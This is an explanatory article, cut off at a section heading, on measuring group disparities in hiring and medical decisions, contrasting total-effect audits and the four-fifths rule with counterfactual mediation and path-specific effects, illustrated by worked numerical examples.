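# Path-specific effects and disparity ratios in fairness research: how counterfactual mediation differs from total-effect audits

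## Outcome gaps, causal graphs and counterfactuals

Fairness researchers study whether and why decisions about people, such as hiring, university admission or medical referral, differ between groups. The groups are defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law prohibits discrimination or treats it as suspect. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) adds age, disability and sexual orientation, which other non-discrimination laws commonly cover. The outcome is the result of the decision, such as whether a person is hired or admitted, or what salary or risk score they receive.

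A total-effect audit reports a gap in outcomes as one overall figure. Counterfactual mediation analysis estimates how much a protected attribute influences the outcome by each route. It is called "mediation" because some of the influence passes through intermediate variables such as education, and "counterfactual" because it compares what happened with what would have happened under other circumstances. In *PopResume*, a study of language models that screen résumés, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) point out that comparing selection rates is a useful early warning but doesn't explain the mechanism, on which an employer's liability depends. An employer can defend a gap that arises from job-related qualifications, but that defence doesn't cover a gap that arises from applicants' names.

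### Three ways to state a gap

Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians’ Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, showed 720 physicians recorded interviews in which actors played patients with chest pain. Each physician saw one patient and decided whether to refer that patient for catheterization, an examination in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart. The physicians referred 84.7% of the Black patients and 90.6% of the white patients. From that one pair of rates an auditor can compute three different measures:

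- The difference is 0.847 − 0.906 = −0.059, or 5.9 percentage points. Zero means no gap.
- The ratio is 0.847 / 0.906 = 0.93. One means no gap.
- The odds ratio compares odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The odds of referral were 0.847 / 0.153 = 5.5 for Black patients and 0.906 / 0.094 = 9.6 for white patients, so the odds ratio is about 0.57. One again means no gap.

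Schulman and colleagues reported the odds ratio, rounded to 0.6, and the finding reached the public as a claim that physicians referred Black patients 40% less often. Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999) summarizes the rebuttal by physicians Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch. Readers had mistaken the odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities. Black patients were about 6.5% less likely to get a referral.

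The size of the slip depends on how common the outcome is. If p₁ is the rate in the disadvantaged group and p₀ the rate in the comparison group, then

odds ratio = ratio × (1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁).

When the outcome is rare, both terms in parentheses are close to 1 and the two measures nearly agree. Here most patients got the referral, so the correction factor is 0.094 / 0.153, or about 0.61, which accounts for almost all of the apparent 40%.

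The difference and the ratio can also give opposite impressions even when both are correct. In an example from the standard textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), a treatment raises the risk of a disease from 1 in a million to 3 in a million. The ratio is 3 and the difference is 0.000002. The ratio is the right measure of how many times the risk has grown, and the difference is the right measure for counting extra cases.

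The three measures would also have failed to show that only Black women had a lower referral rate in the catheterization data. Their rate was 78%, compared with about 91% for white men, white women and Black men. The comparisons by race and by sex gave identical figures because each averaged Black women's rate with one of about 91%. Both figures were correct, but they could wrongly suggest that Black men and white women were also referred less often.

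### A causal graph for a hiring decision

To talk about routes one needs a map of them. A causal graph is a diagram with one node per variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first may directly influence the second. A small one for hiring might look like this:

- race → work experience → hired
- race → hired
- age → work experience, and age → hired
- race ↔ age

Work experience is a mediator because race affects it, for example through schooling or earlier employers' decisions, and it affects who gets the job. The arrow straight from race to hired is the direct path. It covers any difference in how the employer treats applicants of different races with the same experience and age.

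Age is a confounder. Race does not cause a person's age, but in many populations one racial group is younger on average than another, and age affects hiring. Part of the hiring gap between the groups may therefore come from age, and would exist even if race had no influence on anything. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, illustrate confounding with exercise and heart health. If age affects both how much people exercise and how healthy their hearts are, comparing the hearts of people who exercise a lot with those of people who exercise little mixes the benefit of exercise with the effect of age. Age is a cause of exercise in their example but is not a cause of race, so the hiring graph connects race and age with a two-headed arrow, which represents an association that comes from some unrecorded shared background.

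Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) explain in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that an arrow only means one variable may influence another, and the influence may turn out to be zero. Omitting an arrow is a stronger assumption because it rules out a direct influence. For example, an analyst who omits the arrow from race to hired assumes, before looking at any data, that the employer never responds to race itself.

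### The standard fairness model

Drawing every arrow among twenty variables is hard, and people who know the subject well will disagree about many of them. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore proposed a template, the standard fairness model, in which the analyst only sorts variables into four groups:

| Group | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute | X | the characteristic under study, usually with two values |
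| Confounders | Z | variables that X does not cause but that may vary with it |
| Mediators | W | variables that X may influence |
| Outcome | Y | the decision or result |

The example is COMPAS, a software tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, use to predict whether people will reoffend. X is race, Z contains age and sex, W contains juvenile offenses, prior offenses and the degree of the charge, and Y is the prediction. The template does not specify the arrows within each group, so nobody has to decide whether juvenile offenses influence the degree of the charge or the other way round.

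In return, the analyst has to assume that hidden causes are limited to those the template allows. It has a two-headed arrow between X and Z, which lets unrecorded background factors link them, but it has no other two-headed arrows. In hiring, suppose that family connections help some people get both experience and the job, and that the data don't record these connections. Then a hidden cause links W and Y, and the template as it stands is wrong for that case.

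The model is now widely used. *PopResume* applies it to résumé screening, *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) adapts it to data on the time until an event occurs, and *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) uses it as the starting graph for an automated analysis.

Sorting variables into four groups requires judgment about what causes what. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder, while Yu and colleagues treat an applicant's address, recorded as a US state, as a mediator. Both choices are defensible. If race influences where people live, for instance through housing discrimination, then address is a mediator and any gap that runs through it is part of the effect of race. An analyst who instead treats residence as background that varies with race would exclude that portion of the gap from the effect. Two analysts could make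 these different choices with the same dataset, and the data would not settle which is right.

### Potential outcomes and observed averages

A potential outcome is the outcome a person would have if an attribute X took a particular value. Y₁ is the person's outcome if X were 1, and Y₀ is the same person's outcome if X were 0. For anyone whose actual value is 1, Y₁ is what happened and Y₀ is unknown. Hernán and Robins stress that this is a missing data problem, because each person has several potential outcomes and we observe only one. Effects on individuals therefore generally can't be determined, so analysts work with averages.

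Two sorts of average are easy to confuse here. The observed average for group 1, written E[Y | X = 1], describes the people who are actually in group 1. The average potential outcome E[Y₁] describes the whole population as it would be if everyone had the value 1. Hernán and Robins show how far apart they can be with an invented family of twenty Greek gods, some of whom receive a heart transplant:

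| | With transplant | Without transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among those who actually had this treatment | 7 of 13 (54%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Deaths if all twenty had had this treatment | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

A transplant does not change the death rate in this family, but the observed rates make it look harmful, as one would expect if the sicker gods were the ones who got new hearts. The rates in the bottom row are equal because the transplant would kill six of the gods and save another six.

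The two averages are equal under some conditions. Schulman and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to one of 144 versions of the case, so the physicians who saw a Black patient did not differ systematically from those who saw a white one. The observed 84.7% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of all the physicians who would have referred the patient if every one of them had seen a Black actor. No one can randomly assign race to real job applicants. Outside experiments, an auditor needs either a situation without confounders or good records of the confounders, in order to compare people who are alike in those respects.

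The alternative is easy to picture for a heart transplant but much harder to picture for race or sex. It is unclear exactly what would be changed, and this is a serious difficulty for the whole approach. Splitting an effect by path also requires a nested counterfactual in addition to Y₀ and Y₁, in which the attribute takes one value for the decision and another for the mediator.

### The hiring example

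In a hypothetical example, an employer considers applicants from group 0, the comparison group, and group 1, the disadvantaged group. Each applicant is either qualified or unqualified, and the employer hires or rejects each one. Group membership affects qualification, and both may affect hiring. There are no confounders, so the graph has only two paths from group to hiring: group → qualified → hired, and group → hired.

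| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share qualified | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Hiring rate among the qualified | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Hiring rate among the unqualified | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The overall hiring rate in each group is the average of its two rates, weighted by how many applicants are qualified and how many are not:

- Group 0: 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38
- Group 1: 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.22

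Because there are no confounders, these observed rates are also average potential outcomes. The employer would hire 38% of all applicants if everyone belonged to group 0, and 22% if everyone belonged to group 1. An auditor could report this gap of 16 percentage points, or express it as a ratio and compare the ratio with a threshold such as the four-fifths rule of US employment law, but neither would explain the gap.

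Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the point with a stylized version of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The six largest departments together admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 30% of the women, a gap of 14 percentage points. (Plečko and Bareinboim write that men were "14% more likely" to get in, but their formula is a difference.) They describe two processes that would each produce this gap. In one, the university ignores sex, but women apply more often to departments that admit fewer people, so 45% of women and 59% of men are admitted. In the other, the department has no effect on admission and the university discriminates in favor of men, admitting 10% of women and 24% of men.

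The two universities can be told apart by the ratio of women's rate to men's, which is 0.76 at one and 0.42 at the other, but employers whose gaps have different causes can match on every overall figure. Suppose a second employer has equally qualified applicants, with a qualified share of 0.6 in both groups. It hires from group 0 at the same rates as the first employer, but hires only 0.30 of the qualified and 0.10 of the unqualified from group 1. The overall rates are again 0.38 and 0.22, and the whole gap comes from unequal treatment. A third employer hires 0.54 of the qualified and 0.14 of the unqualified from either group, but the qualified share is 0.6 in group 0 and 0.2 in group 1. The overall rates are still 0.38 and 0.22, but the whole gap comes from qualifications. The difference, the ratio and the odds ratio are identical for all three employers, so these measures cannot distinguish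 them, however many applications are collected.

Breaking the hiring rates down by qualification separates the three. But interpreting that breakdown causally requires assuming the graph, in which group membership influences qualification and no hidden factor drives both qualification and hiring. For the employer in the table, both routes contribute to the gap. Fewer applicants in group 1 are qualified, and the employer also hires group 1 applicants less often than equally qualified applicants from group 0. How much of the drop from 0.38 to 0.22 is due to each?

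## Measuring the total gap

Before dividing the drop from 0.38 to 0.22 between its two routes, an auditor needs to know whether the drop is large enough to matter, whether chance could have produced it, and whether group membership caused all of it. US employment guidance provides a simple test of hiring rates, so hiring audits usually start with it.

### The selection-rate ratio and the four-fifths rule

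A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom an employer selects. The selection-rate ratio, or impact ratio, is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. In the running example it is 0.22 / 0.38 = 0.58, so group 1 applicants get the job at 58% of the rate of group 0 applicants.

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact, the legal term for a substantially lower selection rate for one group. The rule comes from guidance by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. The employer in the example fails by a wide margin and would have to hire at least 0.80 × 0.38 = 30.4% of group 1 to pass. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, describe the rule as a guideline for spotting possible discrimination, not a legal test.

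A low ratio can also be an accident of small numbers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore count a gap as adverse impact only if it is also statistically significant, which they check with

z = (s₁ − s₀) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) ].

s₁ and s₀ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₀ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the employer treated the groups alike, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

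Suppose 50 people from each group apply to the employer in the example, and it hires 19 from group 0 and 11 from group 1. The ratio is 0.58, but z is −1.75, so the auditor can't rule out chance. If 100 people from each group apply and the employer hires 38 and 22, the ratio is the same but z is −2.47. At these rates, the gap becomes significant at a little over 60 applicants per group.

The rule compares selection rates, and comparing rejection rates can give a very different result. In the catheterization experiment, the referral ratio of 0.93 would easily pass, but the physicians failed to refer 15.3% of Black patients and 9.4% of white patients, a ratio of 1.6. When most people get the favorable outcome, the selection ratio can stay close to 1 even if one group is rejected far more often.

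### The raw gap and the total effect

The four-fifths rule uses the raw gap, the observed difference or ratio in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. The total effect is how much the average outcome would change if the attribute changed and everything it causes changed with it. The two are equal in the running example because it has no confounders. With confounders, they can differ in size and even direction.

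Plečko and Bareinboim give an exact relation between them. For each value x of the attribute, they define a spurious effect,

Sₓ = E[Yₓ] − E[Y | X = x],

which is the average outcome if everyone had the value x, minus the average among the people who actually have it. The raw gap then splits into two parts:

E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0] = (E[Y₁] − E[Y₀]) + (S₀ − S₁).

The first bracket is the total effect and the second is the spurious part. We can check the equation by replacing S₀ and S₁ with their definitions. E[Y₁] and E[Y₀] then cancel, leaving only the two observed averages.

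Nabi and Shpitser invented an example in which the spurious part hides almost everything. Some US states prohibit employers from discriminating on the basis of past convictions, so here the attribute is whether an applicant has a conviction. Gender is a confounder, because it affects both convictions and hiring. Half of the applicants are men, and the other numbers are deliberately extreme:

| | Men | Women |
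|---|---|---|
| Share with a conviction | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Hiring rate with a conviction | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Hiring rate without a conviction | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A conviction sharply lowers the chance of a job for both men and women. But 99% of the applicants with convictions are men, and 99% of those without are women, so the observed rates are

- with a conviction: 0.99 × 0.06 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0595
- without a conviction: 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0515.

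The ratio is 1.16, slightly in favor of people with convictions, so an auditor who looked only at these rates would find nothing wrong. The ratio in effect compares men with convictions to women without them, and this employer prefers men strongly enough to cancel out the penalty for a conviction.

Nabi and Shpitser propose judging the employer by an imaginary randomized trial that assigns convictions by lot. Men and women would then be equally common among people with and without convictions, and the hiring rates would be

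- with a conviction: 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.035
- without a conviction: 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

The ratio is now 0.28. The raw gap of +0.008 is the sum of a total effect of −0.090 and a spurious part of +0.098.

The two calculations use the same four hiring rates and differ only in the weights. The observed rate weights men and women by their shares among people with the given conviction status. The rate under intervention weights them by their shares in the whole population:

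E[Yₓ] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] × P(Z = z),

where Z stands for the confounders. Statisticians call this the adjustment formula. It gives the total effect only if Z contains every confounder that matters, and Nabi and Shpitser warn that in practice some can't be measured. If a further, unrecorded trait made people both less likely to have a conviction and more likely to get a job, adjusting for gender would still leave part of the spurious gap in the answer.

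Confounding can also produce a gap where there is no effect, as in the heart-transplant example. Suppose the employer ignored convictions and hired 6% of men and 1% of women. It would hire 5.95% of applicants with convictions and 1.05% of those without, a ratio of about 5.7, even though a conviction would not change anyone's chances of being hired.

The spurious part of the gap can still matter to an auditor. If group 1 is younger on average and an employer prefers older applicants, group 1 gets fewer jobs, and the employer could change that preference. Plečko and Bareinboim count spurious gaps among the concerns of disparate-impact law, which covers neutral-looking practices that have unequal results. An audit should state whether it reports the raw gap, which is the whole difference in outcomes between the groups, or the total effect, which measures how much of that difference is due to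 group membership.

### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues audited raw gaps in an unusually large set of records from pymetrics, a company that built screening algorithms for employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database by how they played. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. The employers made the final decisions, but each position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for people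 to read, so the researchers treat a missing recommendation as roughly a rejection.

The algorithms recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants and 58.3% from white applicants. The lowest ratio is 0.525 / 0.583 = 0.90, so every group passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled applications in the same way and also found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

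Bommasani and colleagues then applied the test to each position separately, leaving out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. Black applicants' ratio was below 0.80 and statistically significant at 136 of 772 positions (17.6%). Running hundreds of tests will produce some positive results by chance, so the researchers applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged positions to 5%. After the correction, 10.6% of positions were still flagged.

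| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio in the pooled data | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Share of positions with adverse impact, after correction | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had recommended the group at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

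The positions with adverse impact received a disproportionate number of applications. About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against Black applicants.

Pooling can hide such gaps in two ways. First, positions that favor a group can offset positions that disfavor it. Bommasani and colleagues imagine an algorithm that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, yet recommends men and women at equal rates overall. Second, the groups may apply to the positions in different proportions. Suppose one position accepts 80% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, and another accepts 40% and 30%. The ratio is 0.75 at both, so both fail. But if group 0 applies equally to the two positions while group 1 sends 80% of its applications to the less selective one, the pooled rates are 60% and 54%, and the ratio is 0.90.

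Grouping the positions by occupation still hid most of the adverse impact. In computer and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but one position in six had adverse impact after correction. The overall ratio fell below 0.80 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and that group contained only about ten positions.

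The level of analysis matters for regulation too. The federal guidance calls for a separate analysis of each job. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, allows a vendor to supply data from several employers, and the city's worked example appears to merge all the data. Pymetrics could have passed an audit that followed this example.

About 60% of the applicants had no recorded race. Positions with too few self-reports dropped out of the analysis, so the researchers expect that they undercounted adverse impact. The missing data could also distort individual ratios in either direction if the applicants who reported their race differed from those who didn't.

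The same dataset also shows a harm that group ratios don't measure. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation from the algorithms for any of them, which is more than would happen if each position's decision were independent. Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every employer was about what independent decisions would produce. The difference is probably because pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, so a weak performance could count against the same person at many employers.

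### From the size of a gap to its cause

The position-by-position ratios show which jobs have gaps and how large the gaps are, but not why they arose. An employer that used pymetrics could decide from these ratios which models to examine first.

The models scored people on their gameplay and did not use race as an input, so the graph for a recommendation has no direct arrow from race to the score, and the entire gap must come through the games. Race might affect how people play, for example through schooling or familiarity with similar tests. The groups might also differ in age or country, which might affect play. Or the 50 employees a client chose as examples of success might have shared habits that were more common in one group but unrelated to job performance. All of these could produce the same ratio, but they call for different remedies. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure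 of applicants' ability or of how well the models predicted performance, so they could not tell whether a gap reflected skills that the job needs.

The researchers calculated the extra 11,513 recommendations for Black applicants from raw gaps, without adjusting for confounders, so the figure is not an estimate of how many people lost a recommendation because of their race.

Even without confounding, the total gap can be small when an employer treats women much worse than men with the same conviction status. In the conviction example, gender has no confounders, so the raw gap between men and women is also the total effect. The employer hires 4.96% of women and 6.14% of men, a ratio of 0.81, which just passes the four-fifths rule. Yet it hires women at one-sixth the rate of men among people with convictions, and at one-quarter the rate among people without them. The overall ratio combines this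 worse treatment with women's lower conviction rate, which almost makes up for it.

### The legal standing of the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the Guidelines, a hiring procedure with adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, usually through a study showing that it relates to the job. The Guidelines apply the wider doctrine of disparate-impact liability, under which an employer can break the law without intending to discriminate. The Supreme Court read that doctrine into Title VII in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991.

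In April 2025, the Trump administration's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC has since stopped investigations based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democratic president, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can have their own biases.

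In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that holding employers liable for unequal results, regardless of their likely intent, pushes them to make decisions by race to keep their numbers even. Its main example is the New Haven, Connecticut, fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was unlawful discrimination.

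The opinion acknowledges that the Guidelines are still in effect. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), told clients that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII. In autumn 2026 the EEOC went further and sent a proposed rescission of the Guidelines to the White House for review, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. News coverage up to early December gave no sign that the agency had adopted it. Rescission would remove the federal source of the 0.80 threshold but leave Title VII and local rules such as New York City's unchanged.

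The selection-rate ratio would also still have some use as evidence. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistics can help show intentional discrimination, but it wants plaintiffs to prove that the disparity was caused by the specific practice they challenge, not by outside factors or the employer's other practices. The requirement to identify a specific practice predates the current administration. In 1989 the Supreme Court heard a case against an Alaskan salmon cannery whose cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and whose other workers were mostly white. It held that those percentages alone did not make a case, and that the workers had to identify the hiring practices responsible.

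This legal question about causation is how the employer's practice affected the gap, whereas mediation analysis with a causal graph estimates how group membership affected the outcome. The two questions are similar when the practice is a mediator. If "qualified" in the running example meant passing the employer's own test, a plaintiff challenging the test would need to know how much of the gap passes through the test results, which the overall ratio of 0.58 doesn't show.

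## Defining direct, indirect and path-specific effects

Splitting the drop from 0.38 to 0.22 between qualifications and unequal treatment requires a third hiring rate, which no employer's records contain. This is the rate that would result if the employer treated everyone as a member of group 1, but everyone had the qualifications they would have had in group 0.

### The nested counterfactual

Let Y(a) be an applicant's outcome if their group were a, so that Y(1) and Y(0) are the potential outcomes Y₁ and Y₀. Let M(a) be the value that the mediator, here qualification, would take if their group were a. The nested counterfactual is

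Y(a, M(a′)).

Nabi and Shpitser read the nested counterfactual Y(a, M(a′)) as the outcome if the attribute were a, while the mediator took the value it would have had if the attribute were a′. When a and a′ are the same, it reduces to an ordinary potential outcome, so Y(1, M(1)) equals Y(1).

An applicant might be qualified as a member of group 0 but, because of worse schooling, unqualified as a member of group 1. For this person, Y(1, M(0)) is whether the employer would hire them as a qualified member of group 1. The records do not show this outcome, because they show only how the employer treated the applicant as a qualified member of group 0 or as an unqualified member of group 1, depending on the applicant's actual group.

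Nabi and Shpitser describe a case in which such a combination could physically occur. Smoking exposes people to smoke and nicotine. Suppose smoke causes lung cancer, the mediator, while nicotine affects health only in other ways. A person on a nicotine patch then has a smoker's exposure to nicotine and a non-smoker's exposure to smoke, so their health is Y(smoker, M(non-smoker)).

### Natural direct and indirect effects

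This way of separating effects comes from epidemiology. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that the usual way of estimating a direct effect, adjusting for the mediator, can be biased. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gave the effects their current name, "natural", because each person's mediator keeps the value it would naturally take.

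With group 0 as the baseline, the definitions are

natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))].

The direct effect is the change in the average outcome when the employer treats people differently but their qualifications stay the same. The indirect effect is the further change when their qualifications also change. When we add the two effects, E[Y(1, M(0))] cancels and leaves the total effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

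In the hiring example, 60% of applicants would be qualified if everyone belonged to group 0, and the employer hires 40% of qualified and 10% of unqualified members of group 1. The missing rate is therefore 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.28.

| Employer treats applicants as | Qualifications as in | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | Group 0 | 0.38 |
| Group 1 | Group 0 | 0.28 |
| Group 1 | Group 1 | 0.22 |

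The direct effect is 0.28 − 0.38 = −0.10 and the indirect effect is 0.22 − 0.28 = −0.06, for a total of −0.16. Unequal treatment accounts for 10 of the 16 percentage points and qualifications for the other 6. This split assumes that no hidden factor affects both qualification and hiring.

The direct effect has a counterpart in law. In a 1996 employment case, a US federal appeals court said the main question was whether the employer would have treated an otherwise identical employee of another race the same way. Pearl translates this test into a natural direct effect, as do Nabi and Shpitser. They take "otherwise identical" to mean that job-related characteristics stay as they were before the change of race.

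Natural effects differ from controlled effects, which fix the mediator at one value for everybody. Pearl's example is a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. A patient might take aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug might work for them only with aspirin. The drug would then have no natural direct effect on this patient, because without the drug they would take no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing. But if a doctor fixed the aspirin dose at one tablet, the drug would work, so the controlled direct effect would not be zero.

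There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding a variable constant cannot block an arrow that runs directly from the attribute to the outcome. Before 2001, this led Pearl to conclude that "indirect effect" had no practical meaning. Nested counterfactuals solved the problem by letting the analyst disable the direct arrow.

### When the two routes interact

The calculation changed the employer's treatment first and qualifications second. An auditor could also do it in the other order, starting from a hiring rate in which applicants have group 1's qualifications but the employer treats them as group 0:

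E[Y(0, M(1))] = 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.32.

The drop from 0.38 to 0.32 is an indirect effect of −0.06, and the drop from 0.32 to 0.22 is a direct effect of −0.10. The order of these two steps makes no difference for this employer because it penalizes qualified and unqualified members of group 1 equally, by 10 percentage points.

Now suppose an employer penalizes only qualified applicants. It treats group 0 as before, but hires 25% of qualified and 20% of unqualified members of group 1. If 40% of group 1 are qualified, the group's overall hiring rate is still 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.22. If 60% were qualified, as in group 0, the rate would be 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.23.

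| Order of changes | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, then qualifications | −0.15 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Qualifications, then treatment | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.16 |

The direct effect is larger when computed with group 0's qualifications because more people are qualified and exposed to the penalty. The indirect effect is tiny when the employer treats everyone as group 1, because the employer gives that group little credit for qualifications.

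Both rows are correct, but they describe different changes. The legal test is about an employee who has already suffered the decision, so for a member of group 1 it keeps group 1's qualifications and changes only the treatment. That comparison gives 0.10, not 0.15. A policymaker might instead want to know what gap would remain if employers could not know an applicant's group, and Pearl suggests the indirect effect as the answer. If the employer treated everyone as it now treats group 0, the gap would be −0.06.

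Papers define the indirect effect differently, so their formulas can't always be combined. Nabi and Shpitser define it as the last step of the first row, −0.01. Pearl defines it as the first step of the second row, −0.06. Adding that to the direct effect of −0.15 gives −0.21, which is larger than the whole gap of −0.16. Pearl's theorem therefore subtracts the indirect effect of the reverse change, from group 1 to group 0, which is 0.01, so the total is −0.15 − 0.01 = −0.16. Plečko and Bareinboim also subtract the reverse effect. An audit needs to specify the baseline and the order as well as the numbers.

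This problem does not arise in linear models without interactions. The geneticist Sewall Wright developed path analysis for such models in the 1920s, and social scientists adopted it widely from the 1960s. Each arrow has a coefficient, the effect along a path is the product of its coefficients, and the effects along all the paths add up to the total effect. Nested counterfactuals yield the same effects in these models but also work when the effect of one variable depends on another.

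### Several mediators

"Direct" only means that an effect does not pass through any mediator in the graph. Suppose the employer in the original example interviews every applicant and rates the interview as strong or weak. Qualifications affect the rating, but interviewers also rate members of group 1 lower than equally qualified members of group 0. The graph now has three paths:

- group → qualified → rating → hired
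- group → rating → hired
- group → hired

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the qualified with a strong rating | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Share of the unqualified with a strong rating | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Hiring rate with a strong rating | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Hiring rate with a weak rating | 0.05 | 0.01 |

These numbers reproduce the original hiring rates. For example, the rate for qualified members of group 0 is 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.50.

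A path-specific effect is the effect that travels along a chosen set of paths. The analyst gives the attribute its active value a along those paths and its baseline value a′ along all others. With mediators M (qualification) and W (rating), Nabi and Shpitser write the effect along group → rating → hired as

E[Y(a′, W(M(a′), a), M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)].

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. M(a′) is the qualification a person would have in the baseline group. W(M(a′), a) is the rating interviewers would give someone with that qualification if they treated that person as a member of the active group. Y is the employer's decision about a person with that qualification and rating, whom the employer otherwise treats as a member of the baseline group. M(a′) appears twice because in general qualifications can affect hiring both through the rating and in other ways, although in this example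 they affect it only through the rating.

With group 1 as the active value, the share of strong ratings falls from 0.55 to 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.45. The hiring rate becomes 0.45 × 0.65 + 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.32, so the effect along this path is 0.32 − 0.38 = −0.06. The same method gives the other two:

| Path | Hiring rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| group → qualified → rating → hired | 0.32 | −0.06 |
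| group → rating → hired | 0.32 | −0.06 |
| group → hired | 0.34 | −0.04 |

The earlier direct effect of −0.10 splits into −0.06 through biased ratings and −0.04 at the final decision. An employer could use this result to decide whether to retrain its interviewers or its hiring managers. The earlier analysis was correct, but it could not show where in the employer's process the problem arose.

Pearl pointed out that controlling variables cannot isolate a path such as group → qualified → rating → hired, because both mediators on it have to vary. His definition works on arrows instead, and specifies for each arrow whether the variable at its end responds to the active or the baseline value. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) turns the idea into a procedure that a computer can run:

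1. Draw an applicant's background factors, meaning everything outside the graph that influences their qualification, rating and outcome.
2. Set the group to its baseline value and work out every variable in causal order: qualification, rating, outcome.
3. Set the group to its active value and work through the variables again with the same background factors. When calculating each variable, use the new values of causes that lie on a chosen path to it, and the values from step 2 for its other causes.
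4. Record the final outcome, and repeat for many applicants.

Suppose we want the effect along the path group → rating → hired. In step 2, an applicant is qualified, gets a strong rating and gets the job. In step 3, we recompute the rating with group set to 1 but keep the qualification from step 2. If the rating drops to weak, we recompute the hiring decision using the weak rating but with group still set to 0. The path-specific effect is the average change in outcome over many applicants.

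*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) shows that these counterfactuals are equivalent to ordinary interventions in an expanded graph, where the analyst can set the attribute separately for each arrow. This simplifies the mathematics, but the separate settings may not correspond to anything a person could change in the real world.

### Path-specific effects as measures of discrimination

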